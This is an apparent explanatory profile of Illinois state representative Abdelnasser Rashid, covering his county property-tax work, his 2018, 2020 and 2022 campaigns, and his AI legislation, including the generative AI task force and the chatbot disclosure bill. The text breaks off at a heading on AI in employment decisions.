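# Abdelnasser Rashid: career path to the Illinois House of Representatives and work on AI legislation

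## Who is Abdelnasser Rashid, and what did he do before he was elected?

Abdelnasser Rashid (born July 24, 1989) is a Democrat who has represented the 21st District in the Illinois House of Representatives since January 2023. The district covers part of Chicago's Southwest Side and suburbs to the west and southwest, including Berwyn, Bridgeview and part of Riverside. He won the seat in 2022 after beating a long-serving Democrat in the primary. According to his official page, the Illinois General Assembly's *Abdelnasser Rashid (D)*, he is the first Palestinian American to serve in the state legislature, and he became co-chair of its AI task force. Before his election, he lost two races and spent about a decade in immigrant advocacy, campaign work and Cook County government, where property tax became his main subject.

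### How a bill moves through the General Assembly

The Illinois legislature, called the General Assembly, has a 118-member House and a 59-member Senate. Each session lasts two years, and the 104th runs from 2025 through 2026. The legislator who files a bill is usually its chief sponsor and is responsible for steering it through the chamber. Others can sign on in support, the most prominent as chief co-sponsors.

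In the House, a new bill goes first to the Rules Committee, which decides whether to send it to a committee that handles its subject. If that committee approves the bill, it goes to the floor, where members can amend it at second reading and vote on passage at third reading. The bill then takes a similar route through the Senate, under a sponsor in that chamber. If senators change the text, the House must vote to accept the changes, a step called concurrence, before the bill can go to the governor. A bill that becomes law receives a Public Act number.

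Many bills never get that far. The House sets deadlines for each stage, and a bill that misses one goes back to the Rules Committee. The legislature's website then lists it as "re-referred to Rules". One of Rashid's own bills, on the property taxation of cell towers, has been listed that way since March 27, 2026. Such a bill can't move again unless the committee releases it.

### Who does what in Cook County property tax

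Cook County, which contains Chicago and many of its suburbs, divides the work of taxing property among several elected offices. The Assessor estimates what each property is worth. Owners who think the estimate is too high can appeal to the three-member Board of Review. The Clerk calculates tax rates from the amounts school districts and other local governments request, and also runs elections in the suburbs. The County Board, which has 17 commissioners, passes the county's budget and ordinances but does not value property.

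Rashid built both of his county campaigns on how property assessments can shift taxes from one owner to another. Local governments decide how much money they need before they send out bills, so assessments largely determine how much each owner pays. Suppose a town must raise $1 million from an office tower and a group of houses whose combined taxable value equals the tower's. The tower's owner pays $500,000, and the homeowners together pay the other $500,000. If the tower's owner wins an appeal that halves its taxable value, the owner's bill drops to about $333,000 and the homeowners' total rises to about $667,000, although their houses haven't changed.

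### Harvard, immigrant rights and the Clerk's office

Rashid's parents came to the United States from a rural Palestinian village in the 1960s. In his campaigns he has often described helping his mother at her flea market booth and his father in a small shop, usually to argue that low wages and high property taxes now keep families from reaching the middle class the same way. He went to Harvard. In *Abdelnasser Rashid* (2018), a candidate statement for the Chicago public television station WTTW, he said he took a semester off to help elect Barack Obama in 2008.

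Rashid received his bachelor's degree in 2011 in Social Studies, Harvard's interdisciplinary program in the social sciences, with a minor in computer science. He reported the minor in *Abdelnasser Rashid*, a questionnaire he answered for the Daily Herald, a suburban newspaper, during the 2018 race. His official biography lists only the degree.

After college he returned to Chicago and joined the Illinois Coalition for Immigrant and Refugee Rights, an advocacy group, where he became policy director. In 2015 he was field director for Jesús "Chuy" García, a county commissioner who ran for mayor of Chicago and lost to Rahm Emanuel. A field director organizes the volunteers who knock on doors and call voters. In 2016 he was deputy state director in Illinois for Bernie Sanders's presidential campaign. An earlier version of his Illinois General Assembly biography listed the García and Sanders posts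 and his job at the Clerk's office.

He started that job in about 2015 as policy director to David Orr, who was then County Clerk, and spent his last two years there as deputy chief of staff. The liberal campaign group MoveOn endorsed him in *Abdelnasser rashid* (2018) and credited him with helping to draft the office's guide to running for public office. MoveOn also described him as co-chair for two years of Our Revolution Illinois, part of the organization that grew out of the Sanders campaign.

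The other accounts of his work for Orr come from Rashid himself. He said he worked to protect elections against cybersecurity breaches and to widen access to the ballot. In a WTTW statement for the March 2018 primary, he also said he had worked on merging the Clerk's office with that of the Recorder of Deeds, which kept the county's land records, and put the saving at $20 million over ten years.

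The dates of some of his roles overlap. He left the Clerk's office in July 2018 after, by his account, three years, a period that includes the Sanders campaign and the March 2018 primary. In that primary, he ran for the County Board and, by his account, was also deputy campaign manager for Fritz Kaegi, a candidate for Assessor. His profiles do not explain how he divided his time.

### The 2018 race for the County Board

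Rashid ran in the 17th District, a long strip on the county's western edge, against Sean Morrison, who had held the seat since 2015 and chaired the county Republican Party. Morrison campaigned on tighter spending and his opposition to an unpopular tax on sweetened drinks, which the County Board had recently repealed. Rashid supported the county's minimum wage and paid sick leave ordinances and its public health system, and Reclaim Chicago (2018), a progressive group, endorsed him on those grounds. But he campaigned mainly on property tax.

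Press reports in 2017 had shown that the county's assessments often fell too heavily on poorer homeowners. Rashid told WTTW that owners of downtown skyscrapers were avoiding their fair share and that the appeals process made matters worse. He told the Daily Herald that the county had in some cases copied a commercial property's value from one assessment cycle to the next, and in many cases had used the same value for three cycles in a row. Because the county reassesses each property every three years, the same value could remain in use for nine years.

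A commissioner could do little about this directly, and Rashid largely acknowledged this, noting that the Assessor could change the valuation models without the board. He promised to make sure Kaegi had the necessary tools and to push for changes in state law. In the same questionnaire, he also proposed using technology to deliver county services more efficiently, but he didn't specify which technology or services.

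Rashid narrowly lost the election to Morrison. The Cook County Clerk's *Summary Report* (2018) gives Morrison 61,572 votes (50.57 percent) and Rashid 60,195 (49.43 percent), a margin of 1,377. When Rashid called Morrison to concede the morning after the vote, Morrison led by 2,023 votes, according to the Riverside-Brookfield Landmark, a local newspaper. The Landmark also reported that the county Democratic Party had spent $261,000 to support Rashid.

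Two other suburban Republicans on the board lost that day. Morrison thought he kept his seat because he knew the district, had the backing of 30 of its 32 mayors and had won over many Democrats. Most voters the Landmark spoke to at polling places said they knew little about either man and had voted by party. The district was so evenly divided that a fairly small number of Democrats voting for Morrison would have been enough for him to win.

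### The Assessor's office and the senior exemption

Kaegi won the Assessor's race in the same election, and Rashid went to work for him as chief policy officer. The achievement Rashid has cited most often from that job is House Bill 833, a 2019 law on the senior citizens homestead exemption, which lowers property taxes for homeowners aged 65 and over.

Seniors in Cook County had to reapply for the exemption every year, while other counties could choose to renew it automatically. Anyone who forgot could face a higher bill. The new law let homeowners who already had the exemption keep it without reapplying. In the Cook County Assessor's Office's *Assessor Fritz Kaegi Pledges Swift Implementation for Automatic Renewals* (2019), Kaegi said more than 740,000 seniors had been filing each year.

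An exemption that renews automatically can continue after the person who qualified for it dies. According to LegiScan's *Bill Text* (2019), the law therefore directed the Assessor to make agreements with the County Clerk and the state's Department of Public Health to obtain death records, so data that government agencies already held replaced the annual form.

Rashid wrote of this law, "I led a successful effort to pass legislation," in his 2020 Daily Herald questionnaire, *Abdelnasser Rashid*, and he repeated the claim as a legislator running for re-election. The bill's history is consistent with part of this strong claim. *Assessor Fritz Kaegi Announces Support for Bill Requiring Automatic Renewal* (2019), from Kaegi's office, names Fred Crespo as the chief House sponsor. Laura Ellman sponsored the bill in the Senate, and 40 Democrats signed on as sponsors in total. Camille Lilly, another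 House Democrat, also took credit in *Lilly Highlights New Law to Simplify Property Taxes for Cook County Seniors* (2019). The Assessor's office described Kaegi as the bill's champion in *Signing of Automatic Senior Exemption Bill*.

Rashid was not yet a legislator, so he could not have sponsored the bill. A chief policy officer would ordinarily handle a bill this important to his boss, so he quite plausibly ran the office's side of the effort. The claim that he led the whole effort comes from Rashid himself. The bill was also not especially hard to pass, since both chambers approved it unanimously.

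He also wrote that the exemption would now renew every year, but didn't mention that it was a five-year pilot. Plural Policy's *HB 833* (2019), a legislative tracking page, shows that the law the governor signed on August 23, 2019 covered only tax years 2020 through 2024. Lawmakers later moved the pilot's start forward with a second bill.

### The 2020 race for the Board of Review

In March 2020 Rashid ran in the Democratic primary for the Board of Review's 1st District, which stretched from the northwest corner of the county to the southwest suburbs. This office did have power over the problem he had been describing. He had left the Assessor's staff to campaign full time and was studying for an MBA at the University of Chicago's Booth School of Business.

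His platform was more technical than in 2018. He wanted the board to buy the best market data and technology so that it could decide appeals faster and more accurately. He expected accurate decisions to reduce the number of appeals. He also wanted to let non-lawyers represent homeowners, as many places outside Illinois do.

Rashid's most pointed proposal was that the board should value office buildings using the vacancy rate typical of the market, not each building's own. Assessors commonly value an office building by the income it can earn. They take the rent it would bring in if full, subtract an allowance for empty space and the running costs, and divide the result by a "capitalization rate", the yearly return that investors expect. For a tower with $10 million in potential rent, $4 million in running costs and a capitalization rate of 10 percent, a 10 percent vacancy allowance gives a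 value of (10 − 1 − 4) ÷ 0.10, or $50 million. If the owner persuades the board to use the building's own vacancy rate of 30 percent, the value drops to $30 million. An owner might answer that a buyer would pay less for a tower that is hard to fill, but Rashid's rule would at least prevent owners from getting a tax cut for managing a building badly.

He also wanted the board to publish the capitalization rates, rents and vacancy figures it used in its decisions, so that owners and local governments could see how it reached them. In his statement for WTTW, he summarized his program as better data, better technology to process it and more openness about how officials decide.

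The other candidate was Tammy Wendt, a lawyer from Palos Heights who had never run for office. She took nearly the opposite view of the Assessor's work, saying that commercial assessments had risen unfairly under Kaegi (Griffin, *Wendt nabs Cook Board of Review Democratic nod*). Orr, García, the county Democratic Party and both of Chicago's main newspapers endorsed Rashid, but he lost by a much wider margin than in 2018. Wendt received 110,559 votes (54.45 percent) and Rashid 92,493 (45.55 percent), according to the Cook County Clerk's *Presidential Primary Election Post Election Report* (2020).

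It is hard to establish why he lost. *Mixed bag locally for some Dem endorsed candidates*, in the Riverside-Brookfield Landmark, quotes one of his volunteers blaming "some level of racism and xenophobia" and questions how much a name matters in a contest for an obscure office. That may well be part of the reason, but vote totals alone cannot separate it from the effects of Wendt's message or of holding the election as the pandemic began. His support held up where he had active volunteers, with 55 percent of the vote in Riverside and 54 percent in Brookfield, two suburbs partly in the House district he now represents. Wendt won the seat that November and lost it in the 2022 primary.

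Rashid joined Democracy Partners, a political consulting firm that works for Democrats and progressive groups, in January 2021, according to the firm's staff page, *Abdelnasser Rashid*. The page also lists him as a board member of the Syrian Community Network, a Chicago organization that helps refugees, but does not give his title or name any clients. His later official biographies omit the firm. He had expected to finish his business degree, in finance and economics, in 2022, the year he ran for the House.

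## How did he win the 21st District seat in 2022?

Rashid won the seat by beating Michael Zalewski, a seven-term incumbent, in the Democratic primary on June 28, 2022. He won the primary by 376 votes, although Zalewski had the governor's support and more than twice as much money.

### The new district

After the 2020 census, the Democrats who controlled the General Assembly redrew every legislative district. The new 21st runs from Berwyn and Cicero in the north to Bridgeview and Justice in the south. It includes all or part of 13 suburbs and part of Chicago's Garfield Ridge neighborhood. In the primary, 60 of its 69 precincts were in the suburbs. Matthew Schultz, the Republican candidate, called the district gerrymandered and said its shape made no sense, according to the local reporter Steve Metsch.

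Zalewski had represented an earlier version of the 21st District from 2008 to 2013, and then the 23rd. The new map put his home in Riverside in the 21st, so he ran there as the incumbent while still representing the 23rd. Edgar Gonzalez Jr., who represented the 21st under the previous map, ran in the new 23rd.

Rashid said he had lived in the district for more than five years until the new map left his house in Justice one block outside it (Bong (2022), in *Third time's a charm for Rashid as he wins 21st House seat*). In the first election after redistricting, the Illinois constitution lets candidates run in a district they don't live in if it contains part of their old one. He planned to move to Bridgeview, and the House Democrats listed him as a Bridgeview representative when he took office.

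### Zalewski's advantages

Zalewski chaired the House Revenue and Finance Committee, which handles tax bills. He had helped found a group of moderate House Democrats called the "Mod Squad", and he often carried the party's major revenue bills. One of them set the rates for a graduated income tax that voters later rejected. Nobody had opposed him in a general election since 2008.

Governor J.B. Pritzker came to Riverside for a rally at Zalewski's campaign headquarters the week before the vote. Zalewski's House colleagues also campaigned for him, and unions and Riverside's village president supported him, according to the Riverside-Brookfield Landmark.

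The clearest gap between the candidates was in money. Nowicki's *Major fundraising underdogs among challengers to unseat incumbents* (2022) includes an analysis of their fundraising by Kent Redfield, a political scientist who studies campaign finance. Zalewski raised just over $1 million in about 18 months, and independent committees on his side raised about $96,000 more. Rashid raised $383,000, including $60,000 from family members, his biggest source. That works out to roughly $260 per vote for Zalewski and $91 per vote for Rashid. Redfield called the result "stunning".

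### Madigan and abortion

Property tax was still part of Rashid's platform, but he attacked Zalewski mainly on other grounds. He repeatedly linked Zalewski to Michael Madigan, who had been Speaker of the House for all but two years between 1983 and January 2021. By the time of the primary, Madigan was under federal indictment on bribery and racketeering charges.

One Rashid mailer showed what it called the "Madigan-Zalewski Corruption Family Tree". In the Madigan case, prosecutors alleged that Madigan had demanded that the electric utility ComEd hire Zalewski's father, a former Chicago alderman also named Michael, as a consultant for $5,000 a month. According to the mailer, Madigan had asked Pritzker to appoint Zalewski's wife as chair of the state commission that regulates utilities. Rashid also reminded voters that Madigan and the elder Zalewski were among the party officials who had put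 the younger Zalewski on the ballot in 2008, after the previous representative dropped out.

Rashid's argument was about Zalewski's connections. Prosecutors did not charge Zalewski's father, and their allegation concerned the father's contract, not anything Zalewski had done as a legislator. But the 2008 episode supported Rashid's point that Zalewski owed his start to the party organization.

The other main attack on Zalewski concerned a 2021 vote in which he opposed repealing a law that required notice to a minor's parents before she could have an abortion. He spent much of the campaign pointing to his votes for abortion rights. Four days before the primary, the US Supreme Court overturned Roe v. Wade, the 1973 decision that had protected abortion rights nationwide. Zalewski put on a pink "Pro Choice" T-shirt, handed out others and rented a bus to take people to a protest in Chicago. Some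 voters were not persuaded, and one from North Riverside told the Landmark that he had "equivocated".

Zalewski mostly defended his record, saying he had frozen the gas tax, cut the grocery tax and lowered healthcare costs. He seemed uncomfortable attacking his opponent, though his campaign hit back in mailers and television ads near the end. A Riverside voter who supported him praised his work on ending the state's budget stalemate and winning relief for nonprofits. Members of both parties at the Capitol similarly liked him and thought he took policy seriously.

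### Doors, television and a full name

Miller's *A look at some progressive wins in Democratic primaries* (2022) quotes a Politico interview in which Rashid said he had personally knocked on close to 7,000 doors. Even if many people weren't home, that is a lot for a race in which 8,052 people voted. Volunteers also covered the district. Our Revolution, whose Illinois branch he had once co-chaired, backed him.

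The columnist Ray Hanania thought Zalewski had not taken the challenge seriously. In Suburban Chicagoland's *Preliminary vote shows Abdelnasser Rashid unseats incumbent Mike Zalewski* (2022), he wrote that Rashid campaigned for more than four months before the election and Zalewski for only five weeks. Zalewski had been raising money for much longer, so the five weeks probably refer to his public campaign. Hanania also noted that Rashid visited mayors and other local officials who were going to support Zalewski, told them he understood, and promised to work with them if he won.

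Rashid had less money than his opponent, but enough for direct mail and television. His campaign chairman, former state representative Clem Balanoff, believed Rashid was the first challenger in a state legislative primary to advertise on network television in the Chicago area.

In his earlier races, people had advised Rashid to call himself "Nas", play down his background, and leave out photographs of his family because his wife wears a hijab. He used his full name and the photographs anyway. He told Politico he had trusted that voters who got to know him could "move past any preconceptions".

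### Where the votes came from

Zalewski conceded at about 9 p.m. on election night, when Rashid was ahead by 255 votes with one suburban precinct still to report. Election officials accepted mail ballots until July 12 if they were postmarked by election day. Rashid's lead had grown to about 320 votes by July 8, and the Cook County Clerk's *2022 Post-Election Report* (2022) lists the official margin as 376.

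| Part of the district | Rashid | Zalewski | Rashid's share |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Suburbs | 3,984 | 3,337 | 54.4% |
| Chicago | 230 | 501 | 31.5% |
| Total | 4,214 | 3,838 | 52.3% |

Zalewski easily won the nine Chicago precincts, eight of which were in the 23rd Ward, where he grew up and which his father had represented on the city council. But the nine precincts supplied only 9 percent of the votes. If Chicago voters had split the same way, their turnout would have had to more than double for him to win.

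Zalewski did much worse where he lived, getting 40.2 percent of the vote in the part of Riverside inside the district and 42 percent in his own precinct, according to the local reporting quoted in Miller's *Rep. Zalewski lost his own precinct* (2022). Miller found that two other House Democrats who lost primaries that day, Kathleen Willis and Denyse Wang Stoneback, had both carried their home precincts.

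### Why did Zalewski lose?

Redfield pointed to two changes that made incumbents more vulnerable in 2022. New maps had altered every district, and Emanuel "Chris" Welch, who ran a less centralized political operation, had replaced Madigan as Speaker. Redfield therefore found the defeat of three House Democrats less shocking than it would have been a few years earlier.

That helps explain why 2022 was a good year for challengers, including some with very little money. In a state Senate primary southwest of Chicago, Rachel Ventura beat an appointed incumbent after raising $41,000 to his $801,000. But redistricting is a weaker explanation for the result in Riverside, because Zalewski had lived there for 12 years and his neighbors already knew him.

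Only 20 percent of registered voters in suburban Cook County took part in the primary, the second-lowest turnout for a governor's primary there in more than 30 years. In Berwyn and Lyons townships, which cover much of the district, Democratic ballots fell by about 40 percent from 2018. Redistricting had delayed the primary from March to late June, making it Illinois's first summer primary.

Low turnout gives committed voters more weight, which probably helped Rashid, who had enthusiastic volunteers. Zalewski may also have lost moderate voters to the Republican primary, which had a crowded race for governor, because Illinois voters can choose either party's ballot but not both. There is no count of how many moderates did this. But turnout in Riverside Township, where Zalewski did very badly, was 26.4 percent, one of the highest rates in the suburbs, so low turnout can't fully explain his loss.

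Political insiders disagreed about whether Madigan or abortion had hurt Zalewski more. McGuireWoods Consulting's *2022 Illinois Primary Election Summary* (2022) listed both, along with his moderate views. One anonymous comment on Miller's post said the abortion vote had beaten him. Another commenter, who had canvassed for Zalewski, said Madigan and ComEd sometimes came up at the door but the abortion vote did not. A few conversations with canvassers can't settle the question, and voters who had decided against Zalewski over abortion might not have raised it with his volunteers. Zalewski himself gave a broader explanation, telling Metsch, "It was a bad environment for moderate Democrats."

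The evidence for Rashid's organizing is better, partly because it predates this campaign. He won 55 percent of Riverside's vote in his losing 2020 race for the Board of Review, and in 2022 he took nearly 60 percent in the part of Riverside in the 21st District. The areas are not identical and he had a different opponent, but his earlier races had given him a local following before he challenged Zalewski. One Riverside voter told the Landmark that she had supported him in both of those races, which he lost.

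Still, the race was close enough that several of these factors could have decided it. Zalewski would have won if 189 of Rashid's voters had chosen him instead. The new map and low turnout made an upset possible, while the abortion vote and the Madigan connection gave Democrats reasons to want a change. Rashid's long door-to-door campaign positioned him to benefit.

### The general election and later terms

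Rashid's Republican opponent in November was Schultz, a 27-year-old from Brookfield who was executive director of Taxpayers United of America, an anti-tax group. Both men talked about taxes. Rashid wanted the state to spend more on education so that schools would depend less on property tax. He also called for universal background checks on gun buyers, a ban on assault weapons and protection for workers' rights, and he promised to treat the job as full-time.

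He won on November 8, 2022, with about 66 percent of the vote, 14,800 to Schultz's 7,644. He was again weakest in the Chicago precincts. With one of them still to report, Schultz led there by 1,221 votes to 927, according to Bong, while Rashid was winning the suburbs by more than two to one.

After the primary, Rashid said he looked forward to being the first Palestinian and the first Muslim to go to Springfield, the state capital. In November, he became the first Palestinian American elected to the General Assembly and one of the first two Muslims. The other, Nabeela Syed, is an Indian American Democrat who defeated a Republican incumbent in the northwest suburbs the same day.

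They took office on January 11, 2023, at the start of the 103rd General Assembly. The Illinois House Democrats listed Rashid's priorities as property taxes, affordable housing, inflation, small businesses and workers, education and healthcare, and did not mention AI. He also promised to defend abortion rights, fight corruption and get illegal guns off the streets.

Rashid won another term in November 2024. All 118 House seats were up for election again on November 3, 2026, and he was not among the members retiring. Democrats expanded their supermajorities in both chambers that night, CBS News reported in *Illinois Democrats sweep statewide races, expand already-historic supermajorities in House and Senate* (2026). Their House seats rose from 78 to 84, above the 71 votes needed to override a governor's veto.

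## What is his work in the House, and how did AI become part of it?

Rashid took office in January 2023 and filed a bill to create a state task force on AI about five weeks later, although the House Democrats had not included AI in the priorities they listed for him when he took office. He later co-chaired the task force and based at least one of his subsequent bills on its report. He also works on toxic chemicals, housing and the cost of living.

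### Committees and other legislation

In November 2025 Rashid sat on six House committees, according to the Illinois General Assembly. Two dealt with technology. He was a member of Cybersecurity, Data Analytics, and IT and vice-chair of Small Business, Tech Innovation, and Entrepreneurship (full name from LegiPlex, 2024). The other four were Appropriations–General Services, Energy and Environment, Housing, and a transportation committee for regulation, roads and bridges. This list covers the 104th General Assembly, and the same page does not give his committees for the 103rd.

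The cybersecurity committee handles bills on computer security, data and the state's own technology, and it took up the task force bill in 2023. The small-business committee deals with small companies, start-ups and new technology. But House leaders sent Rashid's chatbot bill to the Consumer Protection Committee and the state's 2026 AI safety bill to the Executive Committee. He was on neither committee in November 2025, so his committee posts explain only part of his role in AI legislation.

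His most celebrated law outside AI is House Bill 2516, which phases out PFAS in consumer products. PFAS, often called "forever chemicals", are long-lasting synthetic chemicals linked to cancer. The Illinois Environmental Council, an advocacy group, gave him an award for the law in 2025. In 2026 Governor Pritzker signed his second PFAS bill, which sets up a committee to help keep the chemicals in wastewater out of the state's water. Rashid also won committee approval for House Bill 3526, which would limit rent increases in mobile-home parks. He announced more than $1 million to replace lead water pipes in Berwyn and four other suburbs. The Illinois House Democrats' *Rep. Abdelnasser Rashid* credits him with passing more than ten laws in all.

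### The task force bill

Rashid filed House Bill 3563 on February 17, 2023, less than three months after OpenAI released ChatGPT. The bill proposed a task force on generative AI, software that produces text, images or other content in response to a prompt. It also covered natural language processing, the broader field of getting computers to work with human language.

When the House passed the bill, Rashid warned in a statement from the Illinois House Democrats that people could use the technology to scam consumers, spread disinformation and gain access to sensitive information. He said many states were taking first steps because of a "regulatory gap". He said he wanted Illinois to protect the public from "both immediate and long-term risks", but all his examples were of immediate misuse.

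Rashid didn't mention his computer science minor or any other personal reason for taking up the subject. The timing suggests he was mainly responding to ChatGPT. A study bill also suited a new legislator because it placed no duties on companies, which gave them little reason to oppose it.

The Rules Committee sent the bill to the cybersecurity committee on February 28, which approved it 13–0 on March 9. Speaker Welch signed on as a co-sponsor on March 20. Rashid filed an amendment the next day but dropped it, and on March 22 the House passed his original text 109–0.

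Robert Peters, a Chicago Democrat, then took charge of the bill in the Senate and amended it twice. His first amendment set a deadline of December 31, 2024 for the task force's report and gave the state's chief information security officer a seat on the task force. His second gave the Attorney General a seat too. The Senate passed the bill 54–0 on May 11, and a week later the House accepted the changes 113–0.

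Pritzker signed HB 3563 on August 4, 2023, and it took effect the same day. The Illinois General Assembly's *Bill Status of HB 3563* (2023) shows no vote against it at any stage, though one member of a Senate committee voted neither yes nor no.

### Who served on the task force

The Illinois General Assembly's *Public Act 103-0451* created 22 seats. The Speaker of the House chose one co-chair and the President of the Senate chose the other. The co-chairs were the bill's two lead sponsors, Rashid and Peters. Each chamber's minority leader chose another member. The rest were state officials or people the governor appointed from schools, business associations, unions, cybersecurity and AI.

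The task force had to hold at least five public meetings, one each in Chicago, Springfield, the Quad Cities, southern Illinois and Metro East (the Illinois side of the St. Louis area). People could attend in person or online. The task force's main duties were to recommend ways to protect consumers' information, draft model policies for schools, and examine how generative AI might affect public services, civil rights, jobs and cybersecurity. The law didn't mention the environment, but it let the task force take up other topics that its members or the public raised.

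The members from unions were Richard Shavzin of the Illinois AFL-CIO, the state's main labor federation, and Dave Beck of AFSCME Council 31, which represents public employees. Members from industry included Angie Aramayo of IBM, Jen Crichlow of the software company Savvi AI and Tyler Diers of TechNet, a lobbying group for technology companies. The Attorney General's office, the state's technology department and its education agencies sent officials. Only three members were legislators, and one of them, Senator Win Stoller, was a Republican.

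The task force first met ten months after the law was signed, and it held all five of its meetings in less than six months.

| Meeting in 2024 | Invited speakers |
|---|---|
| June 4 | The director of Brown University's Center for Tech Responsibility and the co-president of Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group |
| August 12 | A school district official, two university experts and State Representative Janet Yang Rohr |
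| September 18 | A cybersecurity professor and the state's chief information security officer, both task force members |
| October 16 | The president of the W.E. Upjohn Institute for Employment Research, and Shavzin |
| November 15 | Two staff members from the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) and two from the Illinois Environmental Council |

None of these 14 speakers came from a technology company or business group, although the task force said its panelists came partly from industry. Companies had more direct input in the working group on labor and commerce, where Aramayo, Crichlow and Diers served with the two union members. Of the other three working groups, two covered education and one covered cybersecurity.

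The task force had no working group on civil rights, consumer protection or the environment. It relied on its general meetings for those subjects, and the experts it heard were mostly academics and advocates. The co-chairs thanked Public Citizen for its "input and support". This probably helps explain why the report's proposals on civil rights and consumers are so demanding.

### What the task force recommended

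The Illinois Generative AI and Natural Language Processing Task Force's *Report of the Generative AI and Natural Language Processing Task Force* is dated December 2024. Rashid and Peters presented it on January 29, 2025, with representatives of AFSCME, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA and the ACLU. Rashid called the report "a call to action and a roadmap" in the Illinois Department of Innovation & Technology's *State Task Force Releases Landmark Report on the Effects of Generative AI* (2025).

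On labor, the task force wanted the state to train workers whose jobs AI might replace. It also wanted Illinois to base its policy on US Department of Labor principles, under which workers have a say in how employers design and use AI. The principles are not binding, so Illinois would have to pass laws or change its own purchasing rules to enforce them.

The task force's more specific labor proposals included banning workplace surveillance that tracks union organizing and making employers who monitor their staff disclose what data they collect. It suggested making employers, vendors and developers jointly liable for AI systems. It also wanted limits on automated decision-making systems, meaning software that makes decisions about people or helps someone make them. For example, it said public agencies should not rely on such software alone to decide who receives benefits.

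The civil rights chapter covers algorithmic bias and deepfakes, which are realistic fake recordings or images of people. The task force proposed requiring anyone who knowingly spreads a deepfake in an election message to label it. The rule would apply only during a set period before election day, such as 90 days, and would exempt satire and parody. Three bills on the subject had already failed in the 103rd General Assembly.

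Algorithmic bias occurs when software treats some groups of people unfairly. The task force gave two main causes, which are training data that often reflect past discrimination and the biases of the people who build the systems. For example, a hiring program trained on a company's earlier choices might learn to prefer the kinds of people the company used to hire. Companies often reveal little about how their systems work, so a rejected applicant may be unable to find out why.

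To deal with this, the task force recommended:

- extending civil rights laws explicitly to decisions made with AI, as Illinois had already done for employment in 2024 with House Bill 3773
- telling people how a system weighs the information it uses, and disclosing the data used to train it
- having independent auditors test systems for bias before and after they go into use, and publishing the results
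- giving a human the power to overturn a system's decision
- letting people challenge decisions and sue if a system harms them

These measures would cover much more than generative AI. The task force defined generative AI as software that simulates human-produced content, but its examples of bias included loan pricing and mortgage approval, where a system may only need to produce a score. The report uses "GenAI" for both kinds of software. A law that used the task force's definition could miss many of the systems that worried it, which may be why the task force also called for definitions covering "algorithmic systems".

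The task force wanted consumers to have more control over their personal data, including the right to see it, delete it or keep it out of generative AI systems. It also recommended making it a deceptive business practice to let people believe a chatbot is human. Its environmental proposals were milder, and included incentives for cleaner data centers, standard reporting of energy and water use, more recycling of hardware, and a state commission to monitor AI's environmental impact.

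The task force mostly relied on other people's research. Its own survey of school leaders went to about 8,450 people and drew 219 responses, which it acknowledged were too few to generalize from. Rashid had spoken of long-term risks, but none of the recommendations addressed the possibility that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe. The report comes closest in its summary of federal guidance, which mentions AI-assisted access to chemical, biological and nuclear weapons.

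### Did industry members disagree?

The report contains no dissenting statement from TechNet, IBM or anyone else, and no record of a vote on the recommendations. Some members still may not have supported every proposal, since a group can publish a report like this without each member endorsing all of it.

TechNet later objected to mandatory audits. In May 2026 its representative Ninia Linero told a legislative committee that the audits in Senate Bill 315 would require private firms to make "highly subjective determinations" without national standards. That bill concerned the safety of the most powerful AI models, whereas the task force had proposed audits for bias. Linero's argument about missing standards could apply to both, but it is not evidence of what Diers said on the task force 18 months earlier.

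### The chatbot bill

Rashid filed House Bill 3021 on February 6, 2025, eight days after presenting the report. Under the bill, a business would violate the state's consumer fraud law if it used a chatbot that could mislead a reasonable consumer into thinking it was human, unless the business clearly disclosed that it was not. The bill would apply only to commercial dealings.

The bill closely follows the task force's recommendation on chatbots, and Rashid defended it with an example from the task force's report, in which someone thinks they are talking to a doctor, financial adviser or therapist. Ilana Beller of Public Citizen praised him in the same Illinois House Democrats statement.

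Unlike the task force bill, HB 3021 would regulate businesses, and it met opposition immediately. The Consumer Protection Committee approved it 6–3 in March 2025. Rashid filed an amendment in April, which the committee supported 5–3, but the bill missed the deadline for a House vote and returned to the Rules Committee. That committee released it on February 24, 2026, but it missed another deadline. According to LegiScan's *IL HB3021* (2025), it went back to Rules on April 17, 2026 without ever reaching a full House vote.

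By then the Senate had its own chatbot bill. In May, Senator Rachel Ventura, who won her upset primary on the same day as Rashid, filed the Illinois General Assembly's *Amendment to Senate Bill 317* (2026) to turn that bill into the Consumer Artificial Intelligence Notice Act. The Senate passed it later that month with one vote against (FastDemocracy, 2026). Jennifer Gong-Gershowitz, who had joined Rashid at the launch of the task force's report, led it in the House, where it went to the Executive Committee. Rashid had raised the issue earlier, but other legislators had taken a similar idea further.

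### The attempt to extend the task force

The 2023 law set no end date for the task force, but it required only one report. Rashid wanted the work to continue, so he introduced *HB3646* (Illinois General Assembly, 2025). The bill would let the co-chairs call meetings as often as necessary and require the task force to report periodically.

The House passed the bill on April 11, 2025, with 111 votes in favor, including Rashid's, according to FastDemocracy's *DOIT-AI TASK FORCE* (2025). Peters sponsored it in the Senate, where it missed a deadline and went back to the Assignments Committee on June 2, 2025. LegiScan's *IL HB3646* (2025) lists it as having died in committee. The Senate never voted on the bill, although an Illinois House Democrats announcement said that the Senate had voted to extend the task force.

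The Illinois General Assembly's *HB3646* (2025) now lists Norma Hernandez, another House Democrat, as the bill's chief sponsor in place of Rashid, who is now a chief co-sponsor.

Some Republicans also wanted the task force to do more. Senator Sally Turner introduced the Illinois General Assembly's *SB2117* (2025) to have the task force study how state agencies buy and use generative AI, with an addendum to its report due by December 31, 2026. Her proposal was narrower than Rashid's because it dealt mainly with the government's use of the technology.

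### His part in the frontier AI safety law

Illinois's most prominent AI law so far is SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, which Pritzker signed on July 6, 2026. It requires the largest AI developers to publish plans for managing catastrophic risks and to report serious incidents. They must also undergo an independent audit every year (Dougherty, *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks*, 2026). The law takes effect on January 1, 2027. The requirements for risk plans and audits start a year later (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026).

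Rashid co-sponsored the bill, but its chief sponsors were Daniel Didech in the House and Mary Edly-Allen in the Senate. LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026) shows that he signed on May 27, 2026, shortly before the House passed it 110–0 that day. The total is eight short of the full House, so it doesn't prove that he voted, but he almost certainly voted yes, since he had just co-sponsored the bill. He was one of 59 House sponsors, half the chamber.

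The law also does not seem to have come from his task force. Its sponsors modeled it on 2025 laws in California and New York, according to *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark AI accountability bill* (Schweikert, 2026). Rashid's main AI bill that spring was House Bill 4980, on automated decisions about workers.

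## What has he done about AI in decisions on jobs?

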